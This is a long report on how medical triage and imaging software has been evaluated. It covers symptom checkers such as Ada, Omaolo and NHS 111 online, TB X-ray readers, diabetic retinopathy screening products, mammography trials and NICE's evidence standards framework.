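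Only two studies examined whether people followed online advice. In the Dutch one, 192 patients said what they intended to do, 35 answered a later survey, and 20 of those 35 had followed the website's advice. Chambers and colleagues concluded that the English service had gone ahead "against a background of uncertainty" about its likely effects.

### Patients in waiting rooms

Hamish Fraser, a co-author of the Lancet letter about Babylon's 2018 test, led one of the first studies to have emergency patients use a symptom checker themselves. Fraser, Cohan and colleagues (2022) recruited 40 adults at the emergency department of Rhode Island Hospital in the US in autumn 2019 for *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*. The patients answered the Ada app's questions on a tablet before seeing a doctor. Neither the patients nor the staff treating them saw Ada's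 conclusions. The team excluded patients with injuries or mental health problems and those who were most critically ill.

Three emergency doctors who had not met the patients then read what each patient had entered and listed up to three diagnoses. The researchers compared these lists, and Ada's, with the diagnoses from the hospital visit. The comparison was possible for 30 patients.

| A hospital diagnosis was | Ada | Average of the three doctors |
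|---|---|---|
| Listed first | 30% | 47% |
| In the top three | 63% | 69% |

Ada reached 70% when all five of its suggestions counted. With so few patients, chance could explain the gaps in the table. Even with three attempts, the doctors missed the diagnosis in about three in ten cases, so part of Ada's shortfall came from the limits of what a patient can type into a tablet. Real patients also lack the clear answers that come with vignettes. For 11 of the 33 patients with complete records, the final hospital diagnosis was only a symptom, such as chest pain.

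For triage, the doctors reviewed Ada's advice to 37 patients. By majority vote, they fully agreed with it for 62% and thought it safe but too cautious for 24%. At least one doctor considered the advice unsafe in eight cases (22%), at least two did in five cases (14%), and all three did in two cases (5%). The 95% Wilson interval for the 14% figure is 6% to 28%. The doctors judged Ada only against the symptoms the patient had entered, so if a patient left out the most important symptom, the doctors could rate dangerous advice as safe.

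Chan, Lai and colleagues ran a larger study in Canada, *Performance of a new symptom checker in patient triage* (2021). They put tablets running a decision tree designed by Chan in the waiting rooms of two emergency departments and three family medicine centres. The final analysis covered 581 patients. To set the reference standard, Chan and Lai used the treating doctor's diagnosis and plan to sort each case into emergency, urgent, routine or suitable for home care, without seeing the software's advice.

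The software was right in 73% of cases, compared with 58% for the patients' own choice of where to go. It caught all ten emergencies, though with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 72%. It wrongly recommended home care in nine urgent cases, several of them broken fingers, hands or toes. Chan and colleagues calculated that hospital visits would have fallen by 55% if the hospital patients had followed the software's advice.

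The comparison with patients favours the software because everyone in the study had already gone to a hospital or clinic. All 92 people who could have stayed at home therefore counted as having chosen wrongly, while people who had correctly stayed at home were not in the study and could not raise the patients' score. The study supports using such software to redirect people who have already arrived, but it gives little idea of how the software would perform for people deciding at home whether to seek care.

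Chan and colleagues also excluded 135 patients because the problem they had entered had little to do with the one the doctor recorded. Some may have been trying out the software without wanting to reveal their own details. Excluding them was reasonable for testing the decision tree, but it removed about one patient for every four who remained, and a national service cannot tell such users apart from the rest.

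### Finland's Omaolo against 119 nurses

Omaolo is Finland's national online health service, made by the state-owned company DigiFinland and the medical publisher Duodecim. Its symptom checker uses fixed questions and rules, not AI. Patients choose a questionnaire, such as the one for low back pain, and can send their answers to their health centre. A nurse there usually sees the urgency rating and decides what to do, as *Health Care Professionals' Experiences of Web-Based Symptom Checkers for Triage* describes.

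Liu, Kaila and Koskela (2024), in *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment*, tested the checker on 877 adults at 18 health centres between June 2018 and December 2020. Each patient completed a questionnaire alone in a quiet room. One of 119 triage nurses then assessed the patient before seeing the software's advice. The nurse's decision was the reference standard.

Liu and colleagues compared their results with those of a similar study, in which 378 walk-in patients at an urgent-care centre used Ada, and a nurse also triaged them with a standard hospital method.

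| Software's advice compared with the nurse's | Omaolo, 877 patients | Ada, 378 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Same level of urgency | 54% | 34% |
| More urgent (over-triage) | 29% | 57% |
| Less urgent (under-triage) | 17% | 9% |
| Counted as "safe" | 97.6% | 94.7% |

Omaolo under-triaged nearly twice as large a share of patients as Ada but had the higher safety score. The two studies used different urgency scales, so the table can't be used to rank the products, but it shows that a safety score may be a poor guide to under-triage. Liu and colleagues adopted the lenient rule from the 2020 comparison of eight apps, which counts advice one level too low as safe. Under that rule, Omaolo's advice counted as safe for 130 of the 151 patients it under-triaged.

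The remaining 21 cases went to an expert group, which found no sign that any patient had been in danger. The researchers called the group external, but five of its nine members worked on Omaolo. The researchers did not collect medical records, so they could not check the group's view against what later happened to the patients. They acknowledged that hospital stays or repeat visits within 30 days could have served as the reference standard instead.

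The study also reported a sensitivity of 62.6% and a specificity of 69.2%, which are hard to reconcile with its other figures. The nurses judged 344 of the 877 patients to need urgent treatment, so these percentages would give a positive predictive value of about 57%, but the paper reports 49%. Either way, the advice matched the nurses' judgements much less closely than a headline figure of 97.6% suggests.

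Nurses' decisions can also be wrong. After seeing the software's advice, the nurses wanted to change their decision in 19 cases, often because the patient had told the nurse and the software different things. Patients who needed a sick note may also have influenced some nurses.

Few seriously ill people fill in a questionnaire in a health centre waiting room, so the study's protocol, *User-Initiated Symptom Assessment With an Electronic Symptom Checker*, planned a second part with vignettes of rare and acute cases, judged by an expert panel. Adding vignettes to the ordinary cases from real patients is sensible, because emergencies would otherwise take years to collect.

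The test came late for a national service. It used the 2018 version of the software, and the results came out in September 2024, more than two years after Omaolo received its European certificate as a Class IIa device in May 2022. Liu and colleagues wrote that the safety findings had been "crucial" for keeping the symptom checker in use, so the definition of "safe" had practical consequences.

### Four governments' Covid-19 checkers

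In early 2020 several governments launched online checkers that told people with possible Covid-19 whether to seek care or stay at home. From 18 February, NHS England advised people with suspected infection to contact 111, its existing telephone and online service, instead of going to a healthcare provider, according to *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*. The aim was to keep hospitals from filling up with people who did not need treatment there. England's online checker soon handled more than 500,000 assessments a month.

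In April 2020, researchers at the Gibraltar Health Authority compared England's Covid-19 symptom checker with those of the US, Japan and Singapore. They entered the same 52 invented cases into each, ranging from a mild cough to severe Covid-19, bacterial pneumonia and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and counted how many it referred to any kind of healthcare. Singapore's checker referred 88%, Japan's 77%, England's 44% and the US one 38%. LBC's *Covid symptom checkers failed to identify severe cases* (2021) reports that the English checker left one case, a 72-year-old with a week of fever and cough, at home with no contact from a doctor or nurse.

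The designs explain much of the difference. Singapore's checker collected six pieces of information. It advised anyone who was over 65, had an existing health condition or had had symptoms for more than four days to see a doctor, and anyone who was breathless to go straight to an emergency department. England's checker had people grade how ill they felt. It still advised a person with a week of fever and cough to stay at home if they had given up some, but not all, of their usual activities. Equally ill people could easily grade themselves differently, and a stoical patient would score as less ill.

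None of the four checkers recommended an emergency department for a patient who developed a fever and cough a few days after chemotherapy. Such a patient may have neutropenic sepsis, an infection that the weakened immune system cannot fight, and needs antibiotics within the hour.

These failures are serious because they are specific and anybody could have reproduced them at the time. The overall percentages are weaker evidence. Over-triage raises a tool's referral rate, just as it raises its safety score. The researchers chose the cases themselves and included many that a doctor would want to see, so the results do not show how many mildly ill people Singapore's rules would have sent to clinics. They also pointed out that recorded Covid-19 patients were less likely to die in Singapore and Japan than in Britain and the US. But in April 2020 the recorded death rate depended heavily on how many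 mild cases each country had tested, and a comparison of four countries cannot show that a website affected deaths.

NHS Digital replied that 111 online "is not a diagnostic tool" and that the study had tested an early version, which the agency had since revised repeatedly. The point about the version was fair, since the findings appeared in March 2021, eleven months after the test. The point about diagnosis did not address the criticism, because the researchers had examined whether the checker sent people to the right place, which is its purpose, and not whether it named their disease. HuffPost UK also asked the Department of Health and Social Care for comment but had no response when it published *NHS 111 Digital Symptom Checker 'Fails To Spot Severe Covid Cases'*. Neither article includes a reply from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which ran the American checker. BBC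 News reported that the researchers accepted the English checker had become safer but that they still had "ongoing concerns".

Staff on the emergency ambulance line in Yorkshire made the opposite trade-off that spring. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* followed 12,653 adults with suspected Covid-19 for 30 days, in which 1,405 of them died or needed organ support. Staff arranged an emergency response for 1,335 of the 1,405, a sensitivity of 95%. They did not arrange one for 2,000 callers, of whom 70 died or needed organ support. Missing so few meant sending 4,230 ambulances to people who did not travel to hospital and did not get worse, and the specificity was only 17%. These callers were much sicker on average than visitors to a website, so the figures do not show that staff would have done better than the online checker on the same people.

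### NHS 111 online at full scale

No trial compared areas with and without NHS 111 online before it became a national service, and a randomised trial was no longer possible afterwards. For *A multimethod study of NHS 111 online*, Turnbull, MacLellan and colleagues (2023) instead interviewed 80 people in and around English healthcare and 41 connected with Healthdirect, a similar Australian service. They also surveyed 2,754 people in England, of whom 1,137 had used 111 online.

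Staff described extra paperwork, patients who arrived in A&E without needing to be there, and repeat assessments of people whom 111 had already triaged. If a hospital nurse triages every patient again, the online triage saves the hospital no time, however accurate it is. Many staff did not distinguish the online service from the telephone line, so the study could not establish how much of the extra work came from the website.

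People who had used 111 online also used more of the other urgent-care services than people who had not. Turnbull and colleagues took this as a sign that 111 adds to other care rather than replacing it. The survey cannot establish that, because the users also reported more long-term conditions, and sicker people use more health services of every kind. The users were also younger and better educated. The survey took place entirely online because of the pandemic, so it probably understated the gap between people who can use such a service and people who cannot.

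A sizeable share of respondents said they would probably use 111 online for severe chest pain that went away after a few minutes. Such pain can be a warning of a heart attack, so the service needs high sensitivity for emergencies even though it is meant for less serious problems.

By April 2024 people were completing 661,987 sessions a month, according to *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service*. About 10% ended in an ambulance, 11% in advice to seek emergency treatment and 43% in primary care. Another 8% ended in self-care, or 9% excluding sessions that ended in a prescription, compared with 18% in the 2017 pilots. The combined share for ambulances and emergency treatment, 21%, was the same as on the telephone line in 2017. Both the users and the service had changed since 2017, so these shares cannot show whether the advice became more or less accurate. But they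 give little support to the early hope that a website would lead many more people to look after themselves.

### How often the telephone service is wrong

The error rate of triage software is hard to interpret without the error rate of the service it would replace. In England, that service often starts with call handlers without medical training, who take the caller through the NHS Pathways questionnaire. For about half of callers, a clinician, usually a nurse, then rings back and triages them again with different software.

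Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, linked hospital records to 98,946 calls that had gone through both steps. The calls came from three providers in north-west England between April 2019 and October 2020. The published counts allow a direct comparison of the two steps at one threshold, the decision that a patient needed care within two hours.

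| Decision that care was needed within two hours | Call handlers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 70,428 | 19,984 |
| Of these, went to A&E within 24 hours | 14,616 (21%) | 9,188 (46%) |
| Sensitivity for going to A&E | 78% | 49% |
| Specificity | 30% | 87% |

The call handlers flagged far more of the people who later went to A&E than the clinicians did, but also raised many more false alarms. They also flagged more of the sickest patients. A&E staff assessed 3,003 of the arrivals as needing immediate or very urgent care. The call handlers had said that 53% of these patients needed care within an hour, and the clinicians had said 23%.

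A&E attendance is an imperfect reference standard. Patients who hear that their problem is urgent are more likely to go, which makes the triage look more accurate than it was. Others may have needed care within two hours and received it from an out-of-hours GP, so they count as false alarms although the advice was right. The study also covers only calls that reached the second step, so it leaves out people whom call handlers sent straight to an ambulance or told to look after themselves.

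Sexton and colleagues found that in 1.7% of all calls, a patient whom clinicians had judged non-urgent (able to wait more than six hours) either went into hospital within 24 hours or needed very urgent care on reaching A&E. The error rate was much higher among patients who turned out to be ill. Clinicians had judged as non-urgent 18.6% of the patients who were admitted to hospital and 16.4% of those whom A&E staff put in the two most urgent groups. If software produced similar results, a supplier could truthfully describe it as 98% safe, while a critic could truthfully say that it missed one seriously ill patient in six. Some of these patients may have got worse after the call, and nearly two thirds of those admitted went home within a day.

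There was no single human error rate for software to match, so it could be safer than some clinicians and less safe than others in the same building. After adjusting for patients' age, symptoms and other characteristics, the odds of possible under-triage leading to an admission were more than five times as high at one provider as at another. Between individual clinicians near the two ends of the range, the odds differed about sixteenfold, although all the clinicians used the same software. The odds were also higher for calls of under five minutes than for calls of 10 to 15 minutes.

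A fairer comparison would put the software and the staff through the same cases. The Swedish vendor Platform24 tried a version of this in Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*. Seven doctors entered cases that had reached Sweden's health inspectorate because telephone staff had triaged them wrongly. This is a good way to find out whether software repeats known human mistakes, but it cannot show which is better overall, because it leaves out the cases that staff got right and the software might get wrong.

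Callers abandon nearly 18% of the 20.6 million calls made to NHS 111 each year before they speak to an adviser, according to *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* (Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson, 2026). For the people who make these calls, about 3.7 million a year, the alternative to a website may be no triage.

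## 2019 to 2025: head-to-head tests of imaging software run by public bodies

Software that reads X-rays or photographs of the eye is easier to test fairly than a symptom checker. An X-ray from last year is exactly what the software would have received at the time, so nobody has to invent a patient or type in symptoms. A public body that has kept its images, and knows what doctors or laboratories concluded about them, can compare every product on the same images without letting the sellers choose the cases, which Babylon did in 2018.

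### Tuberculosis: from three products to six

Tuberculosis (TB) programmes were early users of this method because many of them have X-ray machines but too few people to read the films. The software gives each chest X-ray a score, usually from 0 to 100, for how much it looks like TB. People whose X-rays score above a threshold have a sputum test, which checks for the bacteria and costs more than the X-ray reading.

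In 2019 Qin, Sander and colleagues, in *Using artificial intelligence to read chest radiographs for tuberculosis detection*, compared three products on patients in Nepal and Cameroon. They calculated that the software could have cut the number of sputum tests by 66% while still catching at least 95% of cases. But the same threshold gave different results at each site, so they advised choosing a threshold to suit the people being screened.

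Researchers next ran five commercial products on the X-rays of people who came to three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. They recruited everyone aged 15 or over in the order they arrived, and no company had trained its software on the images. All five products were more accurate than the radiologists who read the same X-rays, but only two met the World Health Organization's (WHO) accuracy target for a triage test. All five did worse on older people and on people who had already had TB, whose lungs may carry old scars. Another team tested 12 products on one library of X-rays, and six matched an expert reader.

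WHO recommended the software in 2021. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains that its expert panel considered the three products that carried the European conformity mark by January 2020: CAD4TB version 6, Lunit Insight CXR and qXR version 2. The panel accepted only independent evaluations on images that the developers could not obtain, and it did not know which results belonged to which brand. The evaluators had set each product to detect 90% of the people with laboratory-confirmed TB. The panel then compared the products' specificity with that of human readers in the same studies.

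Fixing the sensitivity makes the comparison fair. Otherwise a company can advertise whichever threshold gives the more impressive number, and products with different thresholds are hard to compare. The panel's comparison of software with human readers was weaker. The studies differed too much to combine, so the panel compared the range of results for each and concluded from their substantial overlap that there was little difference. But ranges can overlap even when one side is consistently worse. If software had a specificity of 60% at one site and 80% at another, and human readers had 70% and 90%, the ranges would overlap even though the human readers' specificity was ten percentage points higher at both sites.

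The panel also argued that the comparison could understate the software's value, because in many places general practitioners without radiology training read the X-rays, and they may be less skilled than the readers in the studies. It noted one clear drawback, which was that the software looked only for TB, while a human reader might also notice another lung disease.

The recommendation covered any brand that performed no worse than the original three in independent tests. In practice, each country had to find out whether a new brand or version met that condition. By 2024 all three products had new versions and many competitors had appeared, so WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software for testing. FIND, a non-profit organisation in Geneva that evaluates diagnostic tests, ran the products on its own platform. Six met the standard for people aged 15 and over, according to a WHO notice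 reproduced in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO still did not recommend the software for younger children.

FIND's results form an annex to WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), with separate chapters for community screening and for use in health facilities. The separation matters because a product can do well in one setting and poorly in the other. Fewer than 5% of people in a typical screening campaign have TB, often at an early stage that is harder to see, while 10% to 20% of people a clinic investigates for TB may have it.

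Outside researchers have continued to check the products in clinics. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (2026) tested seven algorithms on adults who had been coughing for at least two weeks in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. It analysed accuracy overall, by country and by patient group.

### Why each site must set its own threshold

Suppose two clinics use the same software, and each knows from sputum tests that ten of its patients have TB. The software gives those patients these scores:

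| | Scores of the ten patients with TB | Threshold that catches nine |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 38, 47, 55, 61, 66, 72, 80, 85, 90, 96 | 47 |
| Clinic B | 52, 63, 68, 74, 79, 83, 88, 91, 94, 97 | 63 |

Clinic A's patients may have come earlier in their illness, when the X-ray shows less. If clinic A used clinic B's threshold of 63, it would catch six of its ten patients instead of nine. If clinic B used clinic A's threshold of 47, it would catch all ten but would probably send more healthy people for sputum tests. Both clinics use the same software, and a seller could quote a sensitivity of 90% or 60% from clinic A's patients by changing only the threshold.

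Thailand's health ministry found a difference of this kind when it submitted CAD4TB version 7 to the country's radiologists for testing. The Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand's *Performance of Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening in Chest X-Ray Images* (2025) reports results on 1,012 X-rays from five Thai institutions. Three specially certified radiologists read each X-ray, and their majority view served as the reference standard. At the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60, the software flagged 84% of the X-rays that the radiologists considered to show TB. At 46, the threshold that worked best on the Thai images, it flagged 94%.

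For general screening tests that must be both sensitive and specific, WHO sets a minimum of 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. On the Thai images, CAD4TB met this minimum at every threshold from 28 to 53 but not at 60, the manufacturer's recommended threshold. The College concluded that the recommended threshold might suit confirming suspected TB better than mass screening.

To see what the choice means for a programme, apply both settings to 10,000 people of whom 100 have TB, treating the radiologists' view as correct:

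| Threshold | TB cases flagged | TB cases missed | False alarms | Sputum tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 94 | 6 | 881 | 975 |
| 60 | 84 | 16 | 417 | 501 |

The lower threshold finds ten more people with TB but needs 474 more sputum tests, or nearly 50 for each extra case. A well-funded programme might accept that, while one with 600 test kits would not have enough to use the lower threshold. No manufacturer can choose the right threshold in advance, because it depends on the programme's budget as well as its patients.

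The mix of cases matters here, as it does for symptom checkers. In the College's data, 93.5% of the X-rays flagged at a threshold of 46 were true cases, but among the 10,000 people only about 10% of flagged X-rays would be.

The College warned against adopting the threshold of 46 without further checks. It had chosen that threshold on the same images it used to measure the 94%, so that figure is probably somewhat too high for new patients. The images came mostly from hospitals, and the College left out people with HIV or other lung infections, who can be harder to classify. Its reference standard was the radiologists' opinion, so missing a case of TB that did not show on the X-ray would not count against the software.

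A programme that wants its own threshold has to give a sample of its own patients both the X-ray and the sputum test, including people whose X-ray looks normal. Otherwise it cannot tell which cases the software missed. Toolkits such as *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* help programmes do this. Ten confirmed cases are far too few, because if the software catches nine of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. If it catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to between 83% and 94%. The expense depends on how common TB is, since collecting 100 cases would take about 670 patients in a clinic where 15% have TB, but about 10,000 in a community where 1% do.

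### Eye photographs from north-east London

Diabetes can damage blood vessels in the retina, at the back of the eye. This condition, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause sight loss. In England, people with diabetes have their eyes photographed every year or two, and up to three trained graders examine each set of pictures. Software could remove the normal sets from the queue.

For a long time buyers had little to help them choose between products. Grzybowski and Brona knew of only two earlier direct comparisons when they compared two systems on images from a local screening programme in *Analysis and Comparison of Two Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Algorithms* (2021). The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, published a larger comparison in 2021. It tested seven algorithms on its own patients' images but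 did not disclose which company's product received which score. Anonymity may make companies more willing to take part, but buyers learn only that some products are poor, not which ones.

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports an English test that named the companies. The researchers invited 25 companies whose products had, or might have, the European mark for Class IIa devices. Eight took part, and the researchers ran all eight products on 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London in 2021 and 2022. The companies supplied their software but never saw the graders' decisions, and none had trained it on these images. The reference standard was the final human grade for the worse eye. The main measure was whether the software flagged "referable" disease, meaning disease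 serious enough for a specialist to review.

| Product | Sensitivity for referable disease | False alarms among people without it | Visits left for human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
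| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |

Testing the products side by side exposed weaknesses that separate tests would have hidden. DRISTi's 87% sensitivity is above the 85% that England requires of human graders, but EyeArt and OphtAI both found more disease and raised fewer false alarms. On these figures, a buyer would have no reason to prefer DRISTi unless it was much cheaper. MONA and Remidio likewise found more disease than Retmarker and raised fewer false alarms. Choosing between EyeArt and MONA involves a trade-off, because EyeArt misses far less disease but MONA leaves less than half as many visits for people to grade.

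England also expects human graders to have a specificity above 80%. Only Remidio met both human standards, and the six products with the most false alarms all failed on specificity. Rudnicka and colleagues didn't propose holding software to that standard. A false alarm from a grader can send a healthy person to hospital, while a false alarm from software used as a first filter sends the images to a grader, who would have examined them anyway. Even with NEC, the least specific product, graders would have had about a quarter fewer visits to review.

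Most of the disease that the software missed was mild. Three quarters of the referable cases had early retinopathy with changes near the centre of the retina, and sensitivity for these cases ranged from 79.5% to 98.3%. Every product caught at least 95.8% of cases in the two most severe grades. The researchers also followed up missed patients and found that, among 18,887 referable cases in people with good vision, each product missed between 5 and 24 that ended in an urgent referral for diabetic eye disease. This is better evidence of safety than sensitivity alone because it separates patients who needed prompt treatment from other missed cases.

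All eight products had the European CE mark or were waiting for it, yet their false alarm rates differed fivefold. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* warns that regulatory clearance does not ensure a product is ready for use.

### Results for different groups of patients

Moorfields Eye Hospital's *World-first platform for transparent, fair and equitable use of AI in healthcare* gives one reason for testing by ethnicity. Hospitals had long used pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood through the skin, before the devices were found to be less accurate on people with darker skin. Retinal pigment also varies, so software trained mainly on White patients might do worse on others. The north-east London programme suited this testing because 32% of the visits were by White patients, 39% by South Asian patients and 17% by Black patients.

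For severe disease, each product's sensitivity usually varied by less than two percentage points between groups, but by up to seven points among the oldest patients. Rudnicka and colleagues therefore described performance as equitable. The overall results for referable disease were less even, and the table gives them for four of the products. Each cell lists sensitivity, then the false alarm rate.

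| Product | White | Black | South Asian | Aged 75 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyeArt | 97.8% / 35.8% | 98.5% / 48.1% | 98.3% / 39.7% | 97.5% / 56.2% |
| DRISTi | 91.0% / 54.4% | 83.9% / 37.8% | 86.4% / 38.5% | 88.9% / 66.4% |
| MONA | 82.5% / 10.0% | 84.0% / 16.3% | 84.6% / 15.1% | 76.2% / 16.9% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% / 32.5% | 80.3% / 23.6% | 82.8% / 19.4% | 81.9% / 40.4% |

DRISTi and Retmarker flagged Black patients less often than White patients, whether or not they had referable disease, so they missed more disease among Black patients but raised fewer false alarms. EyeArt flagged healthy Black patients more often than healthy White patients. As with the two TB clinics, one threshold can be strict for one group and lenient for another, here within a single population. DRISTi met the 85% standard for human graders on average, at 87.2%, but fell short of it for Black patients, at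 83.9%.

Age made at least as much difference. MONA's sensitivity fell from 90.2% for people under 30 to 76.2% for those aged 75 or over. Cataracts and small pupils blur older people's photographs, which makes them harder for human graders to read too. At the first look, graders recognised 99.4% of the most serious cases as referable in people under 30 and 91.7% in the oldest group. A programme could send all its oldest patients' pictures straight to graders, but it would need results by age, not just an average for the whole population, to know to do this.

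### What a fair test demands

The London test was large because Rudnicka and colleagues had calculated that they needed about 200,000 visits to measure detection of the most advanced form of the disease with similar precision in the three main ethnic groups. Only 1,978 of the 201,438 visits with complete grades, about 1%, involved that form. They found two large head-to-head tests in the earlier literature, but both had been too small to compare groups, and only one had named its vendors.

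Few health services could assemble such a collection quickly. The north-east London programme, which covered more than 150,000 people with diabetes, already held linked images, grades and patient details, but its staff still had to remove identifying details, pass a data protection assessment and move the images to a secure system. Companies had 15 months to submit their software. The images dated from 2021 and 2022, and the results appeared in November 2025, so buyers would need to check whether the version on sale was the one tested. TB programmes had the same difficulty, since WHO's 2021 evidence covered version 6 of CAD4TB and Thailand was testing version 7 by 2025.

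Companies can also decline to take part, and 17 of the 25 invited did. The published list of invited companies includes Google and Digital Diagnostics, which makes the widely known IDx-DR. The researchers suggested that some companies may have feared a poor result, and that those who took part may have trained their software on similar populations. Either would make the eight look better than the market as a whole. Buyers can protect themselves by choosing among the eight, but the test gives them no information about the others.

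The test images also have to stay private, both to protect patients and to keep developers from tuning their software to them, as may have happened with the public 2015 vignettes. WHO therefore insisted that nobody use its test libraries to develop software. Because the images are private, outsiders cannot repeat the test and must trust the people who hold them. In London, those people had no commercial interest in any of the products, and the NHS was among the funders.

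Thailand's smaller test used about a thousand images, which was enough to show that the manufacturer's threshold did not suit the country's screening, but not enough to compare ethnic groups or rare findings. A test of this size is more realistic for many buyers, including NHS hospitals, which were buying chest X-ray software in the same years.

Even a large test has a flawed reference standard. In London, a second grader checked only 10% of the visits in which the first had seen no retinopathy. If the first grader missed early disease that the software caught, the software would usually have been marked as giving a false alarm. The limited checking also makes the graders look more accurate than they were, because they were measured against final grades they had helped to set.

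### Breast screening: from stored images to trials

In British breast screening, two people normally read each mammogram. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers on changes to screening programmes, asked whether the evidence justified using software to replace one reader or to decide which images need both. *Use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis in breast cancer screening* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the published studies for the committee. In the larger studies, which ran software on stored mammograms, most systems were less accurate than a single radiologist and none matched two radiologists deciding together. The reviewers found no study that had measured accuracy prospectively, on women as they came for screening.

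The UK National Screening Committee published its *Evidence summary on the use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis* (2021) for consultation and did not recommend the software. The NHS withdrew its May 2021 *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* in favour of the evidence summary and the committee's statement. The evidence summary is now out of date, because it judged software from before 2021 and later systems have done much better.

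Even with better software, there is still reason to want trials. On stored images, the software's answer does not affect anyone's care. In a clinic, a radiologist who sees a mark on the screen may look harder at that spot and less hard elsewhere, or may come to trust the software too much. A woman flagged by the software still has to come back for a biopsy. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more cancers does not by itself show a benefit.

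Tests on stored images may also overstate the accuracy of software. If the software flags a breast that has cancer but marks the wrong place, a score for the whole breast counts this as a success, though a surgeon would biopsy healthy tissue. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) therefore scored a commercial product on the position of its marks as well as on its rating of each breast. They used 1,200 mammograms from the scheme that checks the skill of NHS readers, so they could compare the software with 1,258 people who had read the same images.

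Trials instead measure interval cancers, which are found between two screening rounds, often because the woman notices symptoms. These should become rarer if software helps radiologists catch dangerous cancers earlier, and more common if it makes them miss such cancers. In March 2026 IT Brief UK's *AI tool boosts NHS breast cancer screening accuracy* reported that an experimental Google system, tested with Imperial College London and the NHS, had identified 25% of the interval cancers that routine screening had missed. The result is encouraging, but it comes from past mammograms, and nobody had recalled those women because of the software. It doesn't show whether radiologists would have agreed with the software or how many healthy women they would also have recalled.

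*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers moved from early demonstrations to randomised trials over the decade to 2025. The best known trial is MASAI, in Sweden, which randomly assigned women to ordinary double reading or to reading with software. The software marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. Radiologists in the software group found more cancers with much less reading work, and interval cancers were no more common than in the other group. This is far stronger evidence than any score on stored images, but it concerns one product used by experienced Swedish readers and does not show whether fewer women will die of breast cancer.

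The UK National Screening Committee wants evidence from Britain's own screening programme. In May 2023 it invited researchers to apply to lead a prospective evaluation (UK National Screening Committee, 2023). In February 2025 the government announced EDITH, a large trial of several AI products in British screening centres.

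## 2018 to 2025: evidence standards, and buying before the evidence

Few NHS buyers could run a test like the one in north-east London, so a hospital or commissioner usually had to judge a product from the seller's documents. Between 2018 and 2021 national bodies published three sets of instructions for judging products this way: an evidence framework from NICE, a buyer's guide to AI, and the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), a checklist of safety and technical documents.

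### NICE's evidence standards framework

NICE built its framework between June 2018 and February 2019, while Babylon was defending its claim to match doctors. Unsworth, Dillon and colleagues (2021), in *The NICE Evidence Standards Framework for digital health and care technologies*, explain that many digital products were reaching the market with little evidence that they worked, and that the usual assessment methods were too slow for software. NHS England, which commissioned the work, set six requirements. The team found eight existing schemes that met some of them, but none defined the evidence a product must have.

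An evaluator sorts the product by function into a risk tier, then looks up the evidence required for that tier. The first full version of NICE's *Evidence Standards Framework for Digital Health Technologies* (2019) put software that diagnoses patients or guides a diagnosis in the top tier, 3b. The minimum evidence was an intervention study comparing people who use the product with people who receive usual care, or with the same people before they used it. The study had to show an improvement in a relevant outcome, such as diagnostic accuracy. Riskier products, such as those whose failure could seriously harm the user, were meant to meet a higher standard, a randomised trial in a setting like the NHS.

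Babylon's 2018 study would not have met the framework's minimum standard, because GPs typed in invented cases and no patient used the software. The 2019 version, however, had no category for triage. Tier 2, which required no study of effectiveness, included apps that "signpost to other services", and a company could have described its symptom checker that way. But tier 2 excluded tools that collect symptoms from users, so a careful evaluator would have rejected that description. The framework also did not cover AI that keeps changing as it learns from new data.

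NICE closed both gaps in August 2022. It put triage systems that use a patient's health data or affect access to care in its top tier, renamed C. It also suggested how its categories might correspond to device classes, with triage software in Class IIa for serious conditions and Class IIb for critical ones, although many symptom checkers were on sale in Class I.

However, the 2022 version has weaker requirements for the study itself. For triage software, one high-quality study in a setting relevant to the UK can be enough, and it may measure either accuracy against a reference standard or agreement with the tests already in use. Agreement is a weak measure because, as in the 2017 NHS 111 pilots, it does not separate dangerous errors from cautious ones. NICE warns that accuracy alone does not prove a benefit to patients, and that buyers should accept less uncertainty where a delay could kill.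 But it sets no minimum sensitivity or sample size for tier C and no limit on over-triage, so two evaluators could reach opposite verdicts on the same study. NICE wanted standards that were "realistic and achievable" for companies.

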